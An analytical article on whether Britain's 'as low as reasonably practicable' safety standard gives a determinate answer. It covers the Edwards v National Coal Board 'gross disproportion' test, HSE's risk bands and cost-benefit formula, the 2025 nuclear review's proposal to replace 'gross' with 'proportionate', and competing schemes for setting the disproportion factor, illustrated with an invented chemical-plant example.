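# Does ALARP Give a Determinate Answer? Critiques of "As Low As Reasonably Practicable" in Safety Science

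## How the ALARP test works

Employers in Britain must by law reduce the risks their work creates to a level that is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). An employer must keep adding safety measures until the next one would cost grossly more than the reduction in risk is worth. The standard applies to coal mines, railways, chemical works and nuclear power stations. Parliament never set a numerical limit, so employers have to work out what the standard requires in each case. Safety scientists, economists and lawyers disagree about whether that exercise has a single right answer.

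The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the regulator that enforces most of this law, publishes the principles its inspectors use, with the stated aim of "consistent and transparent decision-making". But in its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a document on major chemical sites that it has since withdrawn, HSE told its assessment teams that "differences of opinion will arise" and that managers should resolve them.

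### The duty and the 1949 judgment

The duty comes from the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*. Under section 2, every employer must ensure the health, safety and welfare of employees at work "so far as is reasonably practicable". Section 3 extends the same qualified duty to other people the business may affect, such as families who live beside a chemical works. Whoever has the duty is called the duty holder. Lawyers shorten the phrase to SFAIRP and engineers usually prefer ALARP, but HSE applies the same tests to both.

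In a prosecution, section 40 of the Act places the burden of proof on the duty holder, who must show that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. In 1975 a member of Parliament asked the government to move that burden to the prosecution. Hansard's *health and safety breaches proof* (1975) records the minister Harold Walker's answer that defendants would already have considered, as part of their duty, what means of protection were practicable.

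The Act does not define "reasonably practicable". Courts had interpreted the phrase in older statutes, and those cases still influence how lawyers read it, according to the textbook chapter *Reasonably practicable*. In the leading case, Joseph Edwards, a timberman at Marine Colliery, was walking along an underground roadway when a large part of its side fell and killed him, and his widow sued. The Coal Mines Act 1911, as CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board [1949] 1 All ER 743 (CA)* (2017) summarises it, gave mine owners an absolute duty to secure the roof and walls of any roadway that miners travelled along, and they could escape liability only by proving that this was not reasonably practicable.

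In *Edwards v National Coal Board* the Board argued that the roadway had looked strong and shown no sign of a hidden defect. If it had to support this roadway, it said, it would have to support every roadway in every mine, at an impossible cost. The Court of Appeal did not accept that comparison. The question was which roadways needed support, and the Board had never weighed the risk against the cost of dealing with it. The result therefore depended partly on whether risk and cost were compared for one roadway or for all of them.

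Lord Justice Asquith said the owner must make a "computation" before any accident happens, placing the quantum of risk on one scale and the sacrifice needed to avert it, in money, time or trouble, on the other. The owner is excused if there is "a gross disproportion between them", with the risk insignificant beside the sacrifice. Lord Justice Tucker added that the greater the risk, the less weight cost should have. Neither judge put a figure on "gross", and lawyers still dispute how firmly that word binds later courts. HSE treats gross disproportion as the test. It also infers from Tucker's remark that the disproportion needed to excuse the owner should grow with the risk, though it concedes that no authoritative case decides the point.

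### The three bands

Before anyone weighs a particular measure, HSE looks at how large the risk is. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, HSE's 2001 statement of its approach, sorts risks into three bands by the yearly chance that the activity kills a given person.

| Band | Workers | Public | What normally follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intolerable | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 | HSE rules the activity out, whatever its benefits |
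| Tolerable if ALARP | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 10,000 | The duty holder must show that further measures would be grossly disproportionate |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in 1,000,000 | Below 1 in 1,000,000 | HSE does not usually press for more |

The "given person" is hypothetical, for example a child who never leaves the house nearest the site. HSE has a separate figure for societal risk, the chance of accidents that kill many people at once. It regards an accident killing 50 or more as intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE calls all these numbers guidelines to interpret with common sense, and their origins are disputed.

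HSE says the upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000 the yearly death rate was about 1 in 13,000 in farming, forestry and fishing (excluding sea fishing), 1 in 15,000 in mining and quarrying and 1 in 21,000 in construction. These industries were among the most dangerous in the country, yet all of them were well inside the middle band. For nearly every hazardous industry, then, the decision depends on the ALARP comparison. HSE accepts that duty holders must also reduce risks below the lower boundary, which are classed as broadly acceptable, wherever it is reasonably practicable. For example, gas in the home killed about 1 person in 1.5 million a year in the late 1990s, but HSE still took firm enforcement action against landlords who skipped cheap safety checks.

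Most ALARP judgements involve no calculation. Inspectors compare what a duty holder does with relevant good practice, meaning established controls that HSE accepts as normally satisfying the duty. HSE draws these controls from legislation, approved codes and government guidance, and sometimes from standards bodies or trade associations. A practice does not qualify merely because it is common across an industry. Where good practice exists, a duty holder cannot use a cost calculation to argue for doing something less effective.

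The weighing therefore matters most where good practice is missing, out of date or a poor fit. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives new technology as an example. In such cases, the duty holder follows whatever good practice does apply, then goes back to "first principles" and compares the remaining risk with the sacrifice needed to reduce it. Common sense is often enough, but when it is not, HSE suggests cost-benefit analysis (CBA), which converts both the risk and the sacrifice into money.

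### The test as a formula

HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* contains the rule in its barest form: divide costs by benefits, and if the result exceeds a "disproportion factor", the measure is not worth doing for the risk reduction it achieves. Counting only deaths, a duty holder must take a measure unless

C > F × VPF × (deaths prevented)

C is the cost of the measure to the duty holder. It includes installation, operation, training, maintenance and any production lost because of the measure, minus any savings it brings. HSE does not count the extra cost of a "deluxe" version where a standard one would serve. It also ignores whether the duty holder can afford the measure.

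To calculate how many deaths a measure would prevent, an analyst estimates how many people the activity would kill per year on average, with and without the measure, and multiplies the difference by the number of years the measure will last. The result is an expected number of deaths, often a small fraction of one.

The value of preventing a fatality (VPF) is the sum that public bodies use in appraisal for preventing one statistical death. It expresses what people will pay for a small reduction in risk, and HSE stresses that it is not the price of anybody's life. With a VPF of £2 million, a cut of 1 in 100,000 in one person's chance of dying is worth £20. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* puts the total cost to society of a fatal injury at £2,264,000 in 2025 prices, of which £1,694,000 is the human cost and the rest is financial. *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate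 ALARP* (2026), published by the British pipeline operators' trade body UKOPA, instead adjusts HSE's 2001 figure of £1 million for inflation. This gives about £2.5 million, which UKOPA treats as a minimum.

The disproportion factor, F, quantifies the word "gross". If F were 1, the test would be an ordinary balance of costs and benefits. A higher F gives more weight to safety. HSE has no algorithm for choosing F and expects the duty holder to argue for a value "in the light of all the circumstances". F is the limit against which to judge a measure's disproportion ratio, which is the cost of the measure divided by the money value of the harm it should prevent. Safety documents often use "proportion factor" for both F and the ratio.

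HSE would not accept the formula as the whole of the law. It tells its staff that there is "no simple formula for computing what is ALARP", and that a CBA alone does not make an ALARP case. A gap in the formula is a gap in the method HSE recommends for hard cases, but it would take a further argument to show that the legal duty has the same gap.

### A worked example

In an invented example, 400 people live near a chemical plant. Each faces a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of dying from an accident at the plant, which puts the risk in the middle band. No relevant good practice covers the hazard. The operator could spend £400,000 on a system that would halve the risk for 25 years.

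Without the system, the plant would kill an average of 400 × 1/100,000 = 0.004 residents a year. Halving the risk prevents 0.002 deaths a year, or 0.05 over 25 years. At a round VPF of £2 million, that is worth £100,000, or £10 a year for each resident. The system costs £400,000, so the disproportion ratio is £400,000 / £100,000 = 4, and the implied cost per life saved is £400,000 / 0.05 = £8 million.

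The example leaves out discounting, which gives less weight to costs and benefits that arrive later. A rough screening example in HSE's checklist also leaves it out, but HSE permits discounting, at no more than 1.5% a year for future safety benefits. If the operator pays the whole £400,000 at the start, discounting at 1.5% cuts the benefit to about £83,000 and raises the ratio to 4.8.

The example also counts only deaths. In HSE's screening example, an explosion would kill 20 people and injure 340, and the injuries add 39% to the value of preventing the deaths. If injuries added the same percentage here, the ratio would fall to 2.9.

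Two engineers can accept every figure in the file, including the ratio of 4, and still disagree about what the operator must do. If one sets F at 3 and the other sets it at 10, the first will conclude that the operator may refuse the system and the second that the operator must install it. Neither value is unusual, since the rules of thumb that HSE reports for risks to the public run from 2 when the risk is low to 10 when it is high, and this risk lies somewhere between.

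### Two different complaints

The engineers' disagreement is a case of indeterminacy because the rule and the facts together do not fix one answer. Disagreement alone would not prove this. If one engineer had thought the accident three times as likely as the other did, at least one of them would be mistaken about the plant, and better data might show which. But they agree about the plant and differ over F, so more data about the plant would not settle their disagreement.

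The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is in doubt, but it does not settle what counts as gross disproportion. A court must know that before it can decide whether the operator has proved it.

Critics also accuse ALARP of inconsistency, meaning that it gives different answers in cases that are alike in the respects it treats as relevant. Showing this requires comparing at least two cases and deciding which differences matter. HSE accepts that an old plant may end up with a higher remaining risk than a new one, because retrofitting costs more and the plant has fewer years left to run. The test is designed to allow this difference, so it isn't an inconsistency. But HSE excludes ability to pay, so it would be inconsistent to excuse a poor company from a measure that an otherwise identical rich company had to take.

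Either defect can exist without the other. If every engineer in Britain used an F of 5, like cases would come out alike, but the law would still give no reason to choose 5 over 3. Parliament could instead fix F at 3 for railways and 10 for chemical works. Each case would then have one answer, but two communities with the same risk and the same cost of reducing it could get different protection. Fixing a single number for F would settle the two engineers' dispute but would not guarantee equal treatment, because the answer can also vary for other reasons.

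The formula leaves many inputs open. The analyst must decide which costs belong in C, which savings to subtract, and whether to start from the existing plant or from some accepted design. The analyst must also estimate how often the accident will happen. HSE warns that inputs to such analyses can have ranges of a factor of 3 or more, and an error of a factor of 3 would put the plant's ratio as low as 1.3 or as high as 12. Another choice is the VPF (HSE's current figure gives a ratio of 3.5, the pipeline operators' gives 3.2) and whether to raise it for deaths that people particularly dread, as HSE does by doubling it for cancer. The analyst must also decide how to count injuries and illness, what discount rate to use, and how many years to include. The expected deaths are the same whether one explosion would kill all 400 residents together or many small accidents would kill them one at a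 time. HSE believes that the judgement should treat the single disaster as worse, but does not fix by how much. The analyst can assess the system alone or as part of a package, for this site or for every site the company owns. Finally, the analyst must choose the size of F and how steeply it should rise as the risk approaches the intolerable boundary.

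## Whether the law requires "gross" disproportion

A lawyer could ask why F should be more than 1 before the two engineers argue over whether it is 3 or 10. Parliament's phrase is "so far as is reasonably practicable", and the word "gross" comes from Lord Justice Asquith's judgment in *Edwards*. If the law does not require gross disproportion, an employer may be free to refuse any measure that costs more than the harm it prevents.

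### The cases after 1949

Some later judges did not use the word "gross". In *Marshall v Gotham* (1954), another mining case, Lord Reid said that an employer must take a practicable precaution unless doing so would be unreasonable in all the circumstances. He added that courts should not lightly find it unreasonable when lives may be at stake. This test favours safety but does not require gross disproportion. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025) quotes an early judgment in which the test is only whether the time, trouble and expense of the precautions are "disproportionate to the risk involved".

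These differences in wording prove little by themselves. A judge who asks whether a cost is "disproportionate" has not said that a slight disproportion is enough, and where the cost is trivial or enormous, adding "gross" makes no difference. Two later rulings settled other points about the phrase, but not how far the cost must exceed the risk. In *Nimmo v Alexander Cowan* (1967), the House of Lords put the burden of proof on the employer, as the 1974 Act later did. In 2009, Lady Justice Smith, in the Court of Appeal, read Asquith's "quantum of risk" as covering the severity of the harm as well as its likelihood.

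The claimant in the 2009 case, *Baker v Quantum Clothing*, had worked in a Nottinghamshire factory where noise of between 85 and 90 decibels damaged her hearing. The Factories Act 1961 required employers to keep workplaces safe so far as was reasonably practicable. Woods (2011) recounts in *Case Comment* that the trial judge dismissed her claim, but the Court of Appeal held that the Act was stricter than the ordinary law of negligence and that what counted as safe could not change with time. In 2011 the Supreme Court reversed that decision by three to two. The majority held that safety depends on the knowledge and standards of the day, and that until the late 1980s an average employer could rely on a 1972 government code with a limit of 90 decibels.

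Lord Mance, one of the majority, also criticised the gross disproportion test as "an unjustified gloss" on the statute, meaning a condition that judges had added to Parliament's words. He said the Act required the employer "simply to show that he did all that was reasonably practicable".

### Whether the remark binds

According to Fingleton, lawyers disagree about whether Lord Mance's criticism binds lower courts. Only the reasoning that a decision depends on is binding. Mrs Baker lost mainly because the majority did not think her workplace had been unsafe by the standards of its time. A court that has found a workplace safe does not need to ask which further measures were reasonably practicable, so the criticism looks unnecessary to the result. Lord Dyson and Lord Saville joined Lord Mance in allowing the appeals, with Lord Kerr and Lord Clarke dissenting, but Lord Mance presented the criticism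 as his own view.

The point is less clear for two other employers in the case, Meridian and Pretty Polly, which had understood the danger earlier than most. The court held that they were in breach from 1985, after allowing them two years to bring in protection. How soon an employer must act arguably depends on what is reasonably practicable.

The remark was made in a compensation claim under the Factories Act, while modern prosecutions rely on the 1974 Act. That is another reason to discount it, but *Edwards* was also a compensation claim under an older statute, and it came from a lower court. It is also not obvious that the word "gross" decided *Edwards*. The Coal Board lost because it had never weighed the risk against the cost, and it would have lost even under a test of plain disproportion. A lawyer can therefore argue that neither decision depended on what the court said about the word.

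HSE still uses the "gross" disproportion test, and ministers described the case law in those terms in 2026. An employer who relied on Lord Mance would have to persuade a court to depart from HSE's published position. But there are still two competing statements of the rule, and facts about a particular plant can't show which is right, so the rule is indeterminate even before anyone tries to put a number on "gross".

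### The Nuclear Regulatory Review

In February 2025 Keir Starmer, then prime minister, announced a taskforce on nuclear regulation, led by John Fingleton, an economist who had run the Office of Fair Trading. Its report that November made 47 recommendations. It described Britain as the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects and said regulation had played a central part in the decline.

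Fingleton reports "clear evidence" that the case law on gross disproportion is inconsistent, and gives a practical reason for settling the question. Most ALARP assessments in the nuclear industry rest on qualitative argument, but the taskforce wants companies to use cost-benefit analysis more, and a company that has calculated a ratio needs to know what to compare it with. The report also notes that other countries do not use the concept of gross disproportion, and the international commission on radiation protection refers only to "proportionate" decisions.

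Two of the report's examples suggest that the legal threshold is not the main cause of excessive spending. In the first, inspectors reviewing a Japanese-designed reactor objected to the position of its spent fuel pool, citing a limit on lifting height at the Sizewell B power station as relevant good practice. One alternative, a ramp, required a structure 230 metres long. Fingleton calls the alternatives "grossly disproportionate", so the existing test did not require them, and the regulator eventually accepted the original design. The time and money were spent on a dispute over which good practice was relevant. In the second, the Atomic Weapons Establishment saved about £94 million and nine months, without any change in the law, by pressing for proportionate earthquake protection at a new facility.

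Recommendation 8 would nevertheless replace the test with one of whether a measure is proportionate. Regulations would set out six considerations for deciding this, most of which already have a place in the present test.

| Consideration | Place in the present test |
|---|---|
| The nature of the hazard | Partly there: HSE puts a higher value on preventing deaths from cancer |
| How likely it is | Part of Asquith's "quantum of risk" |
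| How severe the harm could be, and how many people it could affect | Also part of the risk |
| The cost, time and difficulty of the measure | Asquith's "sacrifice" |
| Policy guidance from a minister or regulator | Influential in practice, but not part of the statutory wording |
| Whether the measure might prevent a desirable activity | Largely new |

Nail (2025), a lawyer at the law firm Burges Salmon, acknowledges in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk* that the firm had proposed a "substantively identical" test to the taskforce. Nail presents the recommendation as a way to give effect to Lord Mance's remark.

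### Whether the list is more determinate than the word

The six considerations establish what a decision maker has to think about. An operator who ignored the number of people exposed would plainly have applied the test wrongly. But the considerations have no assigned weights, so two people can accept the same facts under all six and still disagree about whether a measure is proportionate.

The guidance consideration could make the test precise if a minister published a figure. Without one, it is close to circular. In its current guidance, HSE tells duty holders to apply gross disproportion, so a court that took the guidance into account would bring back the old test. Fingleton wants HSE to rewrite *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* to match the new regulations, but then the regulations would refer to guidance that refers back to them. Fingleton also wants the rewritten document to "err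 on the side of proportionality", which is hard to apply because a measure can be out of proportion by being too expensive or too weak.

The last consideration might create an inconsistency that the present test avoids. Its wording resembles section 1 of the Compensation Act 2006, which lets courts in negligence cases consider whether requiring a precaution might prevent a desirable activity. Suppose two identical chemical plants, one profitable and the other near closure, each need the same £400,000 safety system. HSE ignores ability to pay, so both owners have the same duty. Under Recommendation 8, only the owner of the struggling plant could argue that the expense would end a desirable activity. People living beside the two plants might then get different protection from the same risk. A court could reject the argument, but the wording does not rule it out.

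"Proportionate" could be read more exactly, as an ordinary balance of costs and benefits with F set at 1. That would be more determinate than "gross", because many values of F could be called gross. The recommendation does not state this reading, and a "multi-faceted consideration" of risk suggests something looser.

The safety system in the worked example has a ratio of 4, so the operator may refuse to install it if F is 1. If the law requires gross disproportion, whether the operator has to install it depends on F.

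The answer under plain proportionality is also fairly stable. Discounting, counting injuries or tripling the accident rate would each leave the ratio above 1, so the operator could still refuse the system. The ratio drops just below 1, and the operator must install the system, only if the accident rate is tripled and injuries are also counted. A threshold of 1 would therefore end the argument about F but leave the other inputs uncertain.

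### What the government has promised

In *Building our nuclear nation*, published in March 2026, the UK government undertook to act on Recommendation 8 but described the reform in two ways. The main text says that the law does not define "grossly disproportionate" and promises a definition to help nuclear employers work out what it means in practice. The implementation plan promises regulations to clarify "the legal definition of proportionality", taking account of the taskforce's suggestions. The first version keeps the word "gross" and defines it, while the second could remove it.

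The scope of the proposed change has also shifted. Fingleton proposed to clarify the 1974 Act itself, which covers every industry. *The Nuclear Regulation Bill* (2026), an article by the barristers' chambers 39 Essex Chambers, says that this would have consequences well beyond nuclear power. The government refers to employers in the nuclear industry. If the new definition applied only to them and differed from the general one, the same statutory phrase would require one level of safety at a nuclear power station and another at a chemical works.

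Even the legal route for the change is unsettled. The taskforce wanted regulations under section 50 of the 1974 Act, while the UK government cites section 15, which contains the power to make health and safety regulations. Section 50 governs how ministers use that power. 39 Essex Chambers suggest that a new Act may be needed to give the change a clear legal basis, particularly since the cases conflict.

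Ministers planned to consult industry and trade unions by summer 2026 and to finalise any changes before the end of the year. The King's Speech in May announced a Nuclear Regulation Bill but gave very little detail. The Proportionality Action Plan, a joint document by government, industry and regulators, was due that summer, and in August 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing* (2026) listed it among the changes still to come.

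At the end of September, *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reported that the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, had found significant progress on only 10 of the 47 recommendations and that some clarifications of risk definitions were more than 90 days late. That delay probably concerns a separate expert panel on tolerable risk, which was due to report by June, and not the definition of "gross". The deadline for the whole programme has not moved. *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (World Nuclear News, 2026) gave it as the end of 2027, subject to legislative timelines, and so did *UK Races to Rewrite Nuclear Rules by 2027* (Bradstock, 2026) in late November. By then the government appeared not to have published the Bill, a draft of the definition or a consultation on it.

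### Objections and the regulator's view

Lawyers have criticised the taskforce's approach to risk. 39 Essex Chambers' *A "Radical Reset" or Regulatory Recalibration?* (2026) points out that proportionality in nuclear regulation has traditionally operated within a highly precautionary framework. If ministers now treat caution as inefficiency, they change the baseline for judging what is proportionate. This criticism applies with some force to Recommendation 8, because the word "gross" is one of the ways the law requires caution. Without it, a regulator could require less and still call its requirements proportionate.

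The Nuclear Institute, the industry's professional body, told the taskforce that the regulatory framework was mostly proportionate but that regulators sometimes applied it disproportionately. If so, a new definition would not address the problem.

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which enforces safety law at nuclear sites, also attributes much of the problem to culture. In the Energy Security and Net Zero Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), ONR's director Paul Fyfe told MPs that the regulator welcomed the taskforce's report and that people had sometimes looked for perfection instead of what was good enough. ONR expected to cut its guidance and documentation by 30% to 40%. But Fyfe saw nothing in the report to suggest that standards should fall, and said they would remain.

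The government likewise says that its definition must maintain the protection of workers and the public. It is hard to see how a move to plain proportionality could do that, because a lower threshold saves money only where it excuses measures that the present law requires. Suppose the example plant were nuclear. If the law now requires an F above 4, the operator must install the system, and the change would let the operator leave 400 residents with twice the risk they would otherwise face. If the law already allows the operator to refuse, the change makes no difference to this plant.

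Mustafa Latif-Aramesh, a lawyer on the taskforce, told the same committee that none of the recommendations would stand in the way of safe nuclear power. He was concerned about projects delayed for "a fraction of a percentage change in safety" when the reactor was already running in another country. He also argued that failing to build creates risks to energy supply and defence. That may justify accepting slightly more risk from a reactor in return for benefits elsewhere, but the people living beside it would still be less protected.

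## What number counts as gross

If the law does require gross disproportion, the operator of the example plant needs a number to compare with the ratio of 4. HSE says the disproportion "must always be gross" but, like the courts, it sets no figure. It suggests looking at the factor used "in comparable circumstances elsewhere".

Operators could sensibly pin down a vague word like "gross" by comparison with earlier decisions if they could see those decisions. A copy of the 2001 text, reproduced with HSE's *HID's approach to 'as low as reasonably practicable' (ALARP) decisions*, has a note citing an internal study of the factors that had arisen in HSE's regulatory decisions. On HSE's current page, that note reads "n/a". Operators have to rely on figures scattered through inquiry evidence, instructions to inspectors and conference papers.

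### The regulators' figures

The oldest figures still cited come from HSE's submission to the public inquiry into Sizewell B, a proposed nuclear power station in Suffolk. HSE dates the inquiry to 1987, although HSE (1992) gives 1986 for the inquiry's report. The submission proposed a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers. For risks to the public, it proposed 2 where the risk was low and 10 where it was high. HSE's nuclear inspectors took these numbers as their starting point, and its Hazardous Installations Directorate (HID), which covered chemical works and other major industrial sites, adopted similar ones. The numbers serve later users as precedents, but HSE's account of the submission gives no reason for any of them and does not define "low" or "high".

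*HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, an instruction to inspectors that HSE has since withdrawn, gives a fuller set of values for F. F is at least 1, and "possibly at least 2", for risks close to the broadly acceptable boundary, and at least 10 at the intolerable boundary. Between the two, it is "a matter of professional judgement".

The schedule gives a reason only for the factor of 2. HID argued that once an analyst allows for uncertainty, a ratio of 2 may not differ significantly from a ratio of 1. But HID also warned that estimates of accident frequency can be wrong by a factor of ten or more. By the same reasoning, a ratio of 5 might not differ significantly from 1 either. A factor of 1 also fits badly with the word "gross", because under it a measure that cost one pound more than its benefits were worth would count as grossly disproportionate.

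HSE's documents also differ on the top of the scale. HID's 10 is a minimum, but in the CBA checklist HSE treats 10 as close to a maximum, describing a higher factor as "unlikely". In its guidance on chemical sites, HSE reports only that an upper value of 10 has been "suggested" and that how the factor changes with risk is "still unclear". Slides from a meeting of the pipeline operators, UKOPA (2006), give the factor as "rarely >~30".

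In 2016, the regulators of chemical sites still gave only a broad range in their guidance on environmental accidents, which is published by SEPA, the Scottish environmental regulator. They put the ratio of cost to benefit at 1 to 10 and acknowledged that nobody had defined it more precisely. At the value of preventing a fatality (VPF) used at the time, that range allowed spending of between £1.8 million and £18 million per life saved.

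Besides Lord Justice Tucker's remark in *Edwards*, HSE has a second reason for making F rise with risk. Estimates of cost and benefit are imprecise, and HSE argues that errors do more damage where the risk is high. But according to a footnote to that argument, uncertainty is generally greatest for unlikely but very severe accidents. The risk to any one person from such an accident may be small, which would put it near the bottom of HID's schedule, where the allowance for error is smallest. Neither reason explains why the scale should stop at 10 rather than 5 or 20. Economists have tried to derive the factor from theory, but HSE's documents do not use their results.

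HSE's screening example, the explosion that would kill 20 people, is more demanding than HID's schedule. HSE values eliminating the explosion, which has a frequency of 1 in 100,000 a year, at £9,283, multiplies by 10, and concludes that it might be reasonable to spend about £93,000. HSE justifies the high factor by the severity of the explosion, and a duty holder who wanted a smaller factor would have to justify it. Nobody in the example faces a yearly risk above 1 in 100,000, so the individual risk is no higher than at the example plant, and HID's schedule reserves a factor of 10 for risks ten times as high.

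Other circumstances can move the factor by unspecified amounts. HSE says an assessment team may raise it if there is a hospital nearby or if many children or elderly people live in the area, because these people are harder to evacuate and may be more vulnerable. SEPA's guidance allows a lower factor for damage to wildlife if the affected species would recover quickly, and applies the full factor if recovery would be slow.

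### Factors that follow individual risk

Some engineers have tried to interpolate between the boundaries with a line. *ALARP Evaluation* (Bowles, 2003), a paper for Australian dam owners, starts from a factor of at least 3 when the yearly chance of death is 1 in a million and at least 10 when it is 1 in 10,000. A former head of HSE had given these numbers orally, and an HSE official passed them on to Bowles.

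Bowles joined the two points with a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic risk axis, where each tenfold increase in risk takes up the same distance. F is 6.5 at the midpoint, a risk of 1 in 100,000. Bowles extended the line below 1 in a million until F reached 1, at roughly 1 in 3.7 million, and kept F at 1 for all smaller risks because Bowles knew of no law that ends the ALARP duty at a low probability. Bowles does not explain why the line is straight or the axis logarithmic.

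The paper's example is an AU$3 million dam upgrade with a ratio of 6.1. The risk before the work is 1 in 10,000, so F is 10 and the upgrade is justified. Bowles also offers a second scale, based on what American federal agencies have accepted or refused to spend per life saved. On that scale, the case for a measure is "strong" up to a ratio of about 17 and "moderate" up to about 66. For the same dam, a measure with a ratio of 15 would have a strong case on the American scale but fall outside the British line. Bowles calls the American ratings illustrative and tells each owner to develop its own.

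Hospital physics provides another version of the line. Kotre, in *Application of ALARP cost-benefit analysis to hospital-based radiation protection*, sets F at 1 at the broadly acceptable boundary and 10 at the intolerable boundary, again with a logarithmic scale of risk. The intolerable boundary is ten times higher for workers than for the public, so workers need a separate line. If p is a person's yearly risk of death, the formulas are:

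Public: F = 4.5 log₁₀(p) + 28

Workers: F = 3 log₁₀(p) + 19

At a risk of 1 in 100,000, these lines give 5.5 for the public and 4 for workers. Kotre checks them against Bowles, the Sizewell B figures, a proposed range of 2 to 10 for offshore workers, and a 1986 National Radiological Protection Board scheme that gave more weight to a dose of radiation as the individual's exposure rose. The logarithmic scale follows Bowles and the Board. Kotre justifies the lines by their agreement with earlier figures, several of which derive from HSE, and acknowledges that the lines have no legal status.

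One of Kotre's examples shows how much the choice of threshold can matter. A designer is considering thicker lead for the wall between a scanner and an office, which would cost about £500 extra. If three people use the office, the most the hospital would have to spend is £1,262 if they are workers and £1,751 if they are members of the public, such as volunteers. For one person, the limits fall to £421 and £584, so the hospital would have to buy the lead to protect a volunteer but could refuse it for an employee at the same desk receiving the same dose. HSE treats the difference between workers and the public as relevant, so this is not strictly an inconsistency. Kotre attributes the difference to the personal benefit workers get from accepting a higher risk.

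Kotre also ties the factor to something different from HSE, without arguing for the change. HSE uses the level of risk before the measure, while Kotre's spending formulas use the size of the reduction. At the example plant, the starting risk is 1 in 100,000 and the measure halves it. Using the reduction instead of the starting risk lowers F from 5.5 to 4.1, which is only just enough to require a system with a ratio of 4.

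### A factor that follows the number killed

Neither line distinguishes one accident that kills 400 people from 400 accidents that kill one each. A scoring method by Martin Goose, an HSE engineer who had spent years assessing safety reports from chemical sites, does. Goose (2006), in *Gross Disproportion, Step by Step*, multiplies three scores and adds 3:

F = (how bad × how risky × how variable) + 3

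"How bad" is the logarithm of the average number of deaths per accident. "How risky" is the logarithm of 100,000 times the expected deaths per year. "How variable" is the logarithm of the ratio of deaths in the worst accident to the average per accident. Goose raises any score below 1 to 1, so F is always at least 4. This minimum respects HSE's insistence that the disproportion must be gross even for small risks, but Goose does not explain in the paper why the added number is 3.

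Goose tried three versions of the method. For a pair of 80-tonne chlorine tanks, where an accident would kill about 20 people on average and 4,515 at worst, the three versions gave factors of 21, 20.3 and 10.3. Goose preferred the version that gave 10.3, having scaled it down so that fewer results would exceed 10, to fit HSE's remark that higher factors are unlikely. The method also counts harm twice, in the scores for "how bad" and "how risky", and Goose says this is intentional.

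At the example plant the expected deaths are 0.004 a year, so the "how risky" score is log₁₀(400), or 2.6. If accidents would kill residents one at a time, the other two scores are 1 and F is 5.6. If one accident would kill all 400, the "how bad" score is also 2.6 and F is 9.8. The operator must install the system in both cases. A measure with a ratio of 4 passes Goose's test at every site in the country, however small the risk.

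| Source | Figures for F | What F depends on | F for the example plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSE, Sizewell B | Public: 2 or 10; workers: up to 3 | Whether the risk is low or high, and who bears it | 2 or 10 |
| HSE, HID schedule | At least 1 (possibly 2), rising to at least 10 | Closeness to the boundaries | Left to judgement |
| HSE, CBA checklist | 10 in the worked example | Frequency and severity | 10, if one accident would kill many and the operator cannot justify less |
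| Bowles | 3 to 10 in the middle band | Individual risk | 6.5 |
| Kotre | 1 to 10 | Individual risk, and who bears it | 5.5 |
| Goose | 4 upwards | Expected deaths, deaths per accident and their spread | 5.6 or 9.8 |

### Between the boundaries

Suppose everyone accepted the simplest reading of HID's schedule for the public, in which F is exactly 1 at a risk of 1 in a million and exactly 10 at 1 in 10,000. The example plant's risk, 1 in 100,000, lies between the two. To find its factor, an analyst has to choose a curve that joins the two points, and there are at least three ordinary choices.

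If F rises linearly with risk, the plant is only 9% of the way up the band, so F = 1 + 9 × 0.09, or about 1.8. If F rises linearly with the logarithm of risk, as in Bowles and Kotre's method, it increases by 4.5 for every tenfold increase in risk. The plant is then halfway up the band, and F = 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. If the logarithm of F rises linearly with the logarithm of risk, F is multiplied by the same factor for every tenfold increase in risk. Halfway up the band, F is then the square root of 10, or about 3.2.

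The system would prevent £100,000 worth of harm and costs £400,000.

| How the analyst joins the points | F for the plant | Most the operator must spend | Must the operator install the system? | Risk at which a ratio of 4 becomes enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line in risk | 1.8 | £182,000 | No | 1 in 29,000 |
| Straight line in the logarithm of risk | 5.5 | £550,000 | Yes | 1 in 215,000 |
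| Logarithms of both | 3.2 | £316,000 | No | 1 in 62,500 |

The three analysts agree about the plant, the VPF and the factor at both boundaries. All of them make F rise with risk, which is all HSE asks for. Agreeing on the factor at both boundaries still does not remove the indeterminacy that divided the two engineers.

The endpoints of the scale are not settled either. Under HID's "possibly at least 2", an analyst can start from 2 instead of 1. Interpolating between the logarithms of risk and the factor then gives a factor of 4.5, and the operator has to install the system after all. Interpolating linearly in risk raises the factor only to 2.7, and the operator can still refuse.

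A logarithmic scale of risk has some merit. If an estimate of accident frequency may be wrong by a factor of ten, an analyst can hardly rely on small absolute differences between risks, and multiples are a more natural unit. The published lines also use this scale, so an operator who followed existing practice would probably arrive at a factor above 4. But the argument applies only to the risk axis. It gives no reason to prefer a factor that rises by equal steps to one that rises by equal multiples, and that choice alone changes the plant's factor from 5.5 to 3.2.

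Societal risk can settle the matter for some plants. HID told inspectors to consider individual and societal risk separately and to require a measure if either comparison supported it. HSE's 2003 text, an earlier version of HID's instruction, extends the limit for accidents that kill 50 people to accidents of other sizes, lowering the tolerable frequency in proportion to the deaths. For 400 deaths, the intolerable frequency is 1 in 40,000 a year and the broadly acceptable frequency is 1 in 4 million. If one accident would kill everyone near the example plant, its frequency of 1 in 100,000 lies between these limits, at 40 times the broadly acceptable frequency. Interpolating the disproportion factor linearly against risk then gives 4.5, interpolating it against the logarithm of risk gives 8.2, and using logarithms of both gives 6.3.

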